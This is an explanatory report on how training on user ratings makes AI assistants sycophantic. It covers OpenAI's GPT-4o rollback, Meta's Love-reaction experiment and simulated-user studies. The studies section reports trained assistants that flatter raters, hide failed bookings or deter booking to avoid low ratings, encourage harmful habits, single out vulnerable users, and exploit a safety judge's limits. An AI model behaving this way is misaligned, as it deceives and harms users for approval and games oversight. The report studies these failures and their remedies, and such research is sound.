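# Decoupled approval, myopic rating and counterfactual feedback as remedies for sycophancy caused by feedback loops

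## What is loop-driven sycophancy, and how does it differ from a badly chosen reward?

Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Developers train chat assistants partly on human ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreeable answers favourably, so the training method alone can produce some sycophancy. Loop-driven sycophancy is the narrower case in which an assistant's answers influence the people whose ratings then train it. For example, flattery puts a user in a good mood, the user rates generously, and training reinforces the flattery. Better instructions for raters or a better scoring model can correct a bias that raters already had, but they don't stop the assistant's answers from influencing the raters.

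Researchers define sycophancy more or less broadly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a questionnaire to measure it, traces the term from Cotra's 2021 description of people who do whatever makes you happy in the short term to the definition that Sharma and colleagues popularized, which is favoring answers that match the user's beliefs over true ones. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) need a countable measure, so they use how often a model endorses a false belief conveyed in the user's message. This measure excludes praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) defines agreement as taking up the user's position, and praise as how highly the model rates the position, the work or the person. A model can do either without the other, and most of the excessive praise in that study was for things users had produced. The wider definition of sycophancy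 needs to cover both, because a user who is told that a weak business plan is brilliant may never have stated a belief about it.

### From a rating to a trained assistant

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in three stages. First, developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Second, they sample several of the model's answers to a prompt, ask people to compare or rank them, and use those judgements to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Third, the assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable.

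The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to link comparisons to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). An answer that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Training looks for the scores that best explain the raters' choices under this formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes this as inferring a hidden reward from noisy preferences that differ between people. The calculation uses the raters' choices but not their reasons, so flattery gets a high score if it wins comparisons.

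Reinforcement learning then amplifies any preference in the scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. For that set-up, Shapira and colleagues use an exact expression for the ideal result: the trained assistant gives answer y to prompt x with probability proportional to π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)), where π_base is the starting model, r is the score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If β is 1 and flattering answers score two points higher than candid ones, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. A model that flattered 20% of the time before training would then do so about 65% of the time.

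Whether a loop can form depends on who the raters are and how often the cycle repeats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that production systems rarely make a single pass, since developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. The raters have mostly been paid annotators, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes growing interest in signals from users themselves, such as a thumbs-up, which cost the company nothing and arrive continuously. Users grade answers to their own questions, after reading them and perhaps acting on them, while annotators typically grade answers to somebody else's. The model also has far more information about users, because a conversation reveals a good deal about the person who will rate it, whereas the model ordinarily has no information about an annotator.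 Williams and colleagues mention an exception for annotators who hold the conversations themselves.

### Fixed proxies and closed loops

A fixed proxy is a measure of answer quality that differs from what its designers want but does not change in response to the assistant. For example, a reward model that overvalues long answers is a fixed proxy if nobody retrains it. A closed loop is a training arrangement in which the assistant's answers influence the people or the data that produce its later reward.

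Standard reinforcement learning assumes that such loops don't exist. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call this the secure feedback assumption, meaning that the reward the learner observes always equals the true reward, whatever the learner does. This is reasonable for a chess program, which can't change the rules that decide who won, but much less so for their main example, a personal assistant that learns from its user's reported satisfaction. Getting the user hooked on addictive games would make the user's preferences easier to predict, and so easier to satisfy. Ratings would rise, even though the user might never have endorsed the plan beforehand.

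As early as 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed feedback loops among the sources of reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend. Its example was an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still, until clicks no longer indicate which ads are useful. The paper classed this as a special case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

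Statisticians study the same structure under the name performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the population that the model is about. Retraining on the changed data may not solve the problem, because the retrained model shifts the data again (see the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Lee and Zrnic (2026) add in *Partially Performative Prediction* that real data also drifts for reasons unrelated to the model. This applies to chat assistants too. If users start rating warm answers more highly, the assistant may have caused this, or their tastes may have changed on their own.

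A fixed proxy reward can also make sycophancy worsen during training, so the worsening alone doesn't show that a loop is at work. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to endorse the user's error in half of them and correct it in the other half, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then sampled N answers per prompt from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest score. A larger N increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and reduced it where the reward model had favoured correction. The reward models stayed frozen and no people rated the answers, so a static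 reward is enough to make sycophancy grow with optimization. The experiment doesn't show how the reward models came to favour agreement. The people who supplied their training data may always have had this bias, or may have acquired some of it from earlier assistants.

A feedback loop can also run through the data without changing how raters judge. When developers retrain the reward model on answers from the latest assistant, the assistant in effect determines which answers people compare. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) treats this as a case of performative prediction and warns that the process may not settle quickly, since a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the assistant. Such a loop may expose faults in the raters' judgement that earlier answers did not. It cannot make raters fonder of flattery, however, and for sycophancy it is the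 influence on people that needs its own remedies.

### Three sources of error in a rating

Sycophancy can arise without a feedback loop if the rater has a standing bias, a preference for agreement that exists before the assistant responds. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known evidence, an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

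Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for this. An answer that supports the user may simply feel better to raters, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or raters may share the belief and prefer the answer that matches it. If the second explanation accounts for much of the bias, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is, but do not test this. If they are right, switching from annotators to users as raters could make an assistant more sycophantic without a feedback loop, because users would prefer answers that match their own beliefs even if the assistant had not influenced them.

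The next error is carry-over, in which the answer a user receives changes the mood or belief in which that user rates. Someone who has just read that their plan is excellent feels good and perhaps now believes it, and the rating reflects both. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "cognitive state" for a person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate an answer. This state can also change for other reasons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that sustained strain at work may alter what annotators reward, whether or not the answer agrees with anyone. That would be a state effect without a loop, whereas carry-over requires the assistant's own answer to have caused the change.

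Finally, drift is a lasting change in what users like, caused by repeated exposure. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the incentive to cause drift with a toy example in which a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The first exposure loses the system 100 points because Bob initially objects, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who awards 100 points for each further exposure. A system that maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if the run is longer than two steps.

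However, drift can occur without long-range optimization of that sort. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) makes the relevant distinction in a short passage on assistants. If training uses a person's evaluation of each action separately, an action gets no reward for shaping the person's later preferences, but it may still shape them. If it does, later training rewards whatever suits the new preferences.

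Kumar and colleagues built a simulated environment with a physical counterpart to carry-over and drift. It stores the learner's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the learner can push either block. Pushing one corrupts the current value, but the next update corrects it. Pushing the other, the reference point, corrupts the current value and every later one.

Calling drift an error takes a judgement about what the user's interests are. A user who has come to enjoy warm encouragement may simply have changed their mind, and their earlier taste was not necessarily the right one. Carroll and colleagues show that Bob would want one policy before he is influenced and a different one afterwards, and that the mathematics gives no basis for choosing between them. They also show that the influence can look welcome if the same numbers are given a different story. The definition of sycophancy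 already contains this judgement about interests, but it is easier to make about a bad business decision than about a preferred tone of voice.

### The flawed business plan

The numbers in this example are invented. A user shows an assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer, which points out the flaw, is worth 3 to the user, and a flattering answer is worth 1. Raters add a standing bias b = 1 to flattery. Through carry-over, a user who has received flattery adds 3 to whatever they rate next, which in ordinary training is the answer they have just received.

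| What enters the rating of the answer received | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the user | 3 | 1 |
| Worth and standing bias | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Worth and carry-over | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Worth, standing bias and carry-over | 3 | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |

With everything included, flattery beats candour 5 to 3, and training makes flattery more common. If the developers remove only the standing bias, flattery still wins, 4 to 3. If they remove only the carry-over, candour wins, 3 to 2. This ordering depends on the chosen numbers. With b above 2, flattery would win even without carry-over.

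The bias b depends on the answer being rated, and any flattering answer gets it from any rater. The carry-over, the extra 3, depends on the answer that the user received, and it would raise the rating of a candid answer just as much if the user rated one next. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) analyse this second kind of error in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. In their model, a person's approval of an action reaches the learner with an offset added. The offset depends on the situation that the learner's last action produced, whichever action the person is judging. Ordinary reinforcement learning then settles on the action with the highest sum of approval and expected offset. For the business plan, the approvals (bias included) are 3 and 2, the offsets are 0 and 3, and the sums are again 3 and 5. Their remedy, decoupled approval, trains on ratings of answers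 sampled independently of the ones sent. They acknowledge that many realistic kinds of influence do not take the form of a uniform offset.

Drift enters through b, which grows by 0.5 each round the assistant sends flattery. After two such rounds b is 2, and candour and flattery would tie at 3 without carry-over. After three, b is 2.5, and flattery leads by 3.5 to 3 without carry-over and by 6.5 to 3 with it. So in this example, removing carry-over solves the problem if developers do it at the start, but not if they do it three rounds later.

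### Feedback tampering, and a test for remedies

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use the term feedback tampering for cases like this, in which a system influences how people train or update its reward function. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines it more briefly as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. The system does not have to be scheming. According to Everitt and colleagues, a system has an incentive to bring about an outcome if it can do so and if the outcome raises the reward it observes. Flattering the owner of the business plan meets both conditions, whether or not anything in the assistant represents the user's mood.

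They distinguish tampering from gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the reward without changing the process that produces the reward. By this definition, profiting from a standing bias is gaming and drift is tampering, while carry-over is harder to classify. Williams and colleagues, whose models learned to deceive and manipulate simulated users for good ratings, prefer to call this behavior "feedback gaming". They would reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in people, though they grant that the mathematics permits either description. The broader use of "tampering" suits sycophancy better, because even a good mood that lasts a minute can spoil a rating, and both brief and lasting changes call for a remedy that deals with the influence on the rater.

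The proposed remedies differ in whether they would still be needed if the assistant never influenced its raters. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The correction would be useful if raters had a standing bias, even if no answer ever affected them, so it repairs the reward. Decoupled approval would have no purpose if the assistant had no influence on its raters, so it is a remedy for the loop.

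The question is more useful for assessing remedies than for explaining incidents. OpenAI partly attributed the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update to overweighted short-term preference signals, and such signals can contain standing bias, carry-over and drift all at once. A remedy can also pass the test and still be insufficient. In the business-plan example, a penalty of more than 2 points on flattery would make candour score higher than flattery again without changing the carry-over, provided that the developers could reliably recognize flattery and b had not yet begun to grow.

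## What happens when an assistant is trained on its own users' ratings?

Three well-documented cases show what can happen when an assistant is trained on users' ratings. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered people. Meta raised the weight on users' heart reactions in steps and tested the resulting models on the public. Williams and colleagues trained small models for many rounds on simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice. Each time, the assistant pleased its raters more but became worse in other respects. But nobody checked whether real users' standards had changed, so the evidence is stronger on what users reward than on how assistants change users.

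### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI fine-tuned a model on examples of good answers and then applied reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These covered correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users liked the answers, and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's behavior.

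The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered it useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes neither the signals' weights nor a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal.

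When the reward is a weighted sum of two signals, a small change in the weights can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores it 3 points below. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by 2(1 − w) − 3w = 2 − 5w points. It leads by half a point when w is 0.3 and trails by half a point when w is 0.5.

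OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before launch. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small share of users received the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with everyone else's. Those users liked the model. Some of the experienced staff who test each model by hand said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

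Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful. One, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and three employees said that the team opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The accounts disagree about how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to user approval than to the warning.

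User approval therefore influenced the model twice, as a reward during training and as a reason for choosing this version. The second influence would have remained even if OpenAI had removed the thumbs signal.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. Users complained at once. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. So the small test group's approval had not predicted how the most vocal users would react.

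The restored version, a March update known as GG, was also sycophantic, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, so the signal added in April can't be the whole explanation. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, describes an older source of the problem. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices, a practice it called "local user preference optimization". The model did so well with users that engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

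OpenAI did not report that users' rating habits had changed. Its account documents at most one turn of a feedback loop, in which people rated the answers of earlier versions and those ratings trained the next one, followed by a launch decision based on user approval. The Wall Street Journal's account adds more rounds of training but no evidence that people came to rate flattery more highly from one round to the next. A liking for flattery that users had all along would explain everything in both accounts. Carry-over is also a less likely explanation for the paired choices than for the thumbs ratings. Someone choosing between two answers judges both in the same mood, so the mood raises their opinion of both equally and doesn't affect the choice, but it can affect whether they give a single answer a thumbs-up.

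OpenAI promised changes in two statements. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would let more users test models before release. In the later, longer statement, it promised to treat personality faults as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It did not promise to stop training on users' ratings. The company later told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not become too powerful. Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch flattery that people come to regret, but it still relies on the judgement of users, whom the assistant will have influenced for longer.

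Later events look more like drift than anything that happened in April. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users found the new model cold, and Altman restored the old one for paying subscribers. In a memo that December, he asked for "better use of user signals". OpenAI said that it had taken account of feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and 5.2 (Fortune, 2026). Some of those people had become strongly attached to GPT-4o by using it, and their wishes then shaped its successors, closing a loop that ran through product decisions as well as the reward. Nobody knows how many of them acquired their taste for this warmth from GPT-4o and how many already had it.

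### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Meta's study is more informative about cause and effect, because its researchers varied the weight on user approval and held the other weights constant. Meta AI chatbot users can react to an answer with a heart, called the Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict from a conversation whether an answer would receive a heart. They chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same increase in the thumbs-up rate.

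About one answer in a thousand receives a heart. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of one million examples in which hearts made up 10%, and trained a small language model to distinguish answers with hearts from those without. They tested this model on ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had trained directly for hearts. They scored each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average scores and the changes in the share of answers that received hearts in Meta's live A/B tests. They concluded that Meta could use the score, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, to stop releases that users would like less.

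A high correlation of this kind is weak evidence of what happens once a model is trained to increase the score itself. Han and colleagues tested that next. They trained three versions of a larger model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted Love reaction. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

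| Weight on predicted Love | Live Love reactions, compared with weight 0 | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1.0 per thousand answers to 1.1 in one case and 1.28 in the other. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%, and the interval should probably be wider because the calculation treats prompts from the same user as independent. The reward model's average score rose by about 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the reactions it was supposed to predict.

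Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which has no natural zero. Under that model, the gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions means that the first would win about 56% of comparisons on helpfulness, so the loss is real but modest. Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights.

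The most visible change in the models trained for hearts was their tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The length of their answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The most heavily trained version began to say goodbye for no reason. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and got a warm farewell each time. Both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

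People tend to leave a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, so the assistant produced farewells without the pleasant conversation. Han and colleagues report no retraining of the reward model on the new answers, so the failure came from optimizing the assistant against a fixed proxy. Retraining might have fixed this, because users have little reason to reward a farewell given in reply to a greeting, but it would also have closed the feedback loop and exposed the reward to drift.

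Han and colleagues did not directly measure sycophancy, such as how often the models endorsed users' mistakes or overpraised their work, and a cheerful answer can be candid. Two faults in the reward model do point towards sycophancy. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it could do little to discourage agreeable falsehoods, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. Han and colleagues also mention that a reaction late in a conversation may partly reflect earlier answers. A compliment in the first exchange could therefore earn a heart for whatever the assistant writes in the third.

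### Many rounds of training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues kept training models on simulated users' approval to see how bad the results would become, an experiment that would be risky for a company to run on real users. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training.

A thumbs rating applies to a single answer, but the usual method needs two answers to the same prompt. Williams and colleagues used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. KTO needs no separate reward model and adjusts the assistant directly from answers labelled good or bad. For an answer y to a prompt x, it calculates how much more probable the assistant makes the answer than a frozen reference model does: r = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It compares r with a baseline z, which estimates how far the assistant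 has moved from the reference model on average. Training increases σ(c(r − z)) for a good answer and σ(c(z − r)) for a bad one, where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model and c is a constant. This makes good answers more probable and bad ones less probable. The curve flattens at both ends, so an answer whose probability has already shifted a long way has little further effect. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, here z.

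Each round of the experiment had four steps:

1. The current assistant talked with simulated users, starting from one of about 128,000 situations that another language model had written.
2. A language model instructed to take the user's point of view rated each of the assistant's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
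4. KTO updated the assistant on these examples, and the updated assistant started the next round.

Williams and colleagues chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned | Why the rating misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit | The user likes validation |
| Political questions | A user reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | The user likes agreement |
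| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | To claim success, or to put the user off booking | The user doesn't know what happened |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks | The user acts on the advice, enjoys it at first, and rates later messages higher |

The original model behaved almost entirely well, except in some cases of action advice, but this changed after a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit mentioned taking medication from work to sell. The trained assistant called this a temporary loan and gave advice on avoiding notice. Results were similar with three sizes of Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, and with a simpler method that only trains the model to imitate the best-rated conversations. So the harm doesn't seem to depend on KTO or on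 one model.

The settings differ in how much the assistant influences the rater. In therapy talk and political questions, the simulated users already have their preferences, and the assistant learns to exploit this standing bias. Action advice comes closest to carry-over, since the assistant's message leads to an experience that raises the ratings of later messages. No setting contains drift, because the instructions that define the simulated users stay the same throughout. The loop consists of fresh ratings on each new version's answers, and enough rounds of it turned mild agreement into dangerous encouragement. This didn't require long-range planning either, since therapy talk and political questions lasted one exchange, which left no later rating to plan for. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

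In the main runs every user's ratings were exploitable, which is unrealistic for therapy talk, so Williams and colleagues added users who rated harmful encouragement badly. The assistant saw a short profile of each user, which described some as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in them and behave properly with everyone else.

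Information about the user matters so much because it can change whether encouragement or candor earns the higher expected rating. Let p be the probability that a user is vulnerable, G the gain in rating from encouraging a vulnerable user, and L the loss from encouraging anyone else. Encouragement raises the expected rating if pG is greater than (1 − p)L. If G and L are equal, p must exceed one half, so at a base rate of 2% the assistant earns higher ratings by being candid with everyone, unless something in the conversation raises p above one half for particular users.

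An assistant can learn to identify vulnerable users from almost any clue. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the assistant learned to target people who liked red. In another run the opening messages were identical, so the assistant had to tell the users apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

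### Why the benchmarks and safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues ran two standard sycophancy tests on models they had trained on user ratings. The first measures how much a model's accuracy changes when the user adds an opinion to a quiz question. The second measures whether a model's feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution becomes more positive when the user claims to have written it or to like it. Training often had no effect on either score, even when all users were exploitable, and any difference from the original model disappeared when only 2% were.

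The learned behavior also appeared outside the situations in training. For example, the model trained on action advice also lied about bookings. But quiz questions contain few of the cues that trigger the behavior, and an average over ordinary prompts will barely change if the model behaves this way with only a few people. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect outputs on the kind of conversations they train on, which outsiders usually can't do.

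The researchers then tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of harmless and harmful answers. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix. It also improved the models' benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem. The safety data may have had little effect because it did not cover the cases in which vulnerable users kept giving harmful answers high ratings.

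The second safeguard was a veto, in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions: one with a general instruction, one with written principles, one with a five-point harm scale, and one that used vetoed conversations as negative examples. The veto often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was consistently best.

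As a result, the assistant in the booking task stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was shown the failed booking and told that hiding an error from the user was deception, but it often missed this subtler form. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

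These results make sense because users' ratings still decide which conversations count as good among those the judge doesn't veto. If users reward encouragement, the best-rated of these conversations will tend to lie just inside the judge's limit, and training on them moves the assistant towards that limit. A better judge would change the limit, but training would still move the assistant towards it. Williams and colleagues did not test a remedy that changes whose ratings count or when people give them, so their results are not evidence against the loop remedies.

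### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that reliably turn out to be enjoyable. They aimed to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it does. Their main defence is the 2% result, since the danger requires only a few users to be exploitable. They considered a real experiment too costly and ethically doubtful, and point to concurrent work with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can teach models to mislead annotators on factual and coding questions.

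This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how a small minority's ratings enter training. In the simulation, every conversation gets a score. On Meta's platform, users gave a heart to only one answer in a thousand, so the outcome depends on whether vulnerable people rate more or less often than others, which the simulation can't show. A determined minority can still affect the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback can spread false information to all of a model's users.

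Later research has varied the simulated audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that misalignment also emerged in models competing for an audience's approval. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a much gentler set-up, in which the model keeps updating on feedback from simulated users who briefly praise some real feature of each answer, accept refusals without objection and never ask for anything harmful. This design separates the effect of constant affirmation from the effect of users who want bad advice.

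Simulated users are also becoming more lifelike. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on logs of real conversations to produce a private reaction, a rating and a reply at each turn. As a source of reward, these simulators matched set-ups with a separate judge model and used less than half the computing power. Such simulators could make experiments like that of Williams and colleagues more realistic. They could also encourage sycophancy in ordinary training, because a simulator that accurately reproduces users' ratings will also reproduce any preference for flattery in those ratings.

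*PRISM-X* (2026) finds large differences between the conversations of real and simulated users. Real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from their first reply and became steadily more so as the conversation continued. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how readily people go along with an assistant. The paper also provides some of the most direct evidence that real people respond to an assistant's manner. When a model behaved as if it sought a relationship with the user, the user tended to do so more in turn, and vice versa. Simulated users kept up a high level of such behavior however the model responded. These measurements concern what people wrote, and it remains open whether a warm reply also raises the rating they give to the next one.

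## How much of the sycophancy in current assistants comes from that loop?

Nobody has measured the share. Experiments show that people rate flattering answers more highly, and at least two companies have trained models on users' reactions. But there is very little evidence that receiving flattery changes how people rate afterwards, and without such a change their ratings contain only a fixed bias toward flattery. Researchers have also found a great deal of sycophancy in open models trained on fixed datasets. Feedback from live users may add to this in commercial products, but outsiders can't tell how much.

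For the loop to make an assistant more sycophantic, four things have to happen:

1. Users rate flattering answers higher than candid ones.
2. Those ratings enter the reward.
3. Training on that reward makes the assistant more flattering.
4. Receiving flattery changes how users rate, either briefly (carry-over) or lastingly (drift).

### What users reward

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict, adapted from a Reddit post whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved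 of their actions. Participants who received endorsement gave higher ratings on every measure.

| Increase with a sycophantic reply, on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
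| Willingness to return | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

A warm, human-like tone had little effect on these ratings, so people were mainly rewarding the endorsement. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. Users may therefore not recognize flattery, which makes it hard to remove the bias by asking them to rate flattering answers lower.

These experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral assistant, with a second model call removing any validating language from its answers. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and one that challenged them, without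 knowing which was which. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Users may reward flattery only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants were less satisfied with an objective assistant than with an ordinary one, but their ratings of the ordinary one and two more sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. If this holds generally, making an assistant more objective would lower its user ratings, but making it more flattering than it already is would do little to raise them.

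Averages also hide users who dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Some users were annoyed that every answer opened with praise, and one tested the assistant by proposing weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted affirmation. People who post about sycophancy are not a random sample, but the split matters because the simulations by Williams and colleagues showed that an assistant can learn to flatter only the users who reward it.

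### From ratings to a changed model

There is much less public evidence on how ratings enter the reward. OpenAI has described its thumbs signal and Meta its Love reactions, but outsiders rarely learn what other companies use or how heavily they weight it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers mostly train on preferences expressed within a single session, and that retention targets have a similar effect. Their argument is plausible, but they support it with general research on training methods and OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, not with data on the rewards that companies use today. Cheng and colleagues say that optimizing for user satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasement, but their experiments did not test this.

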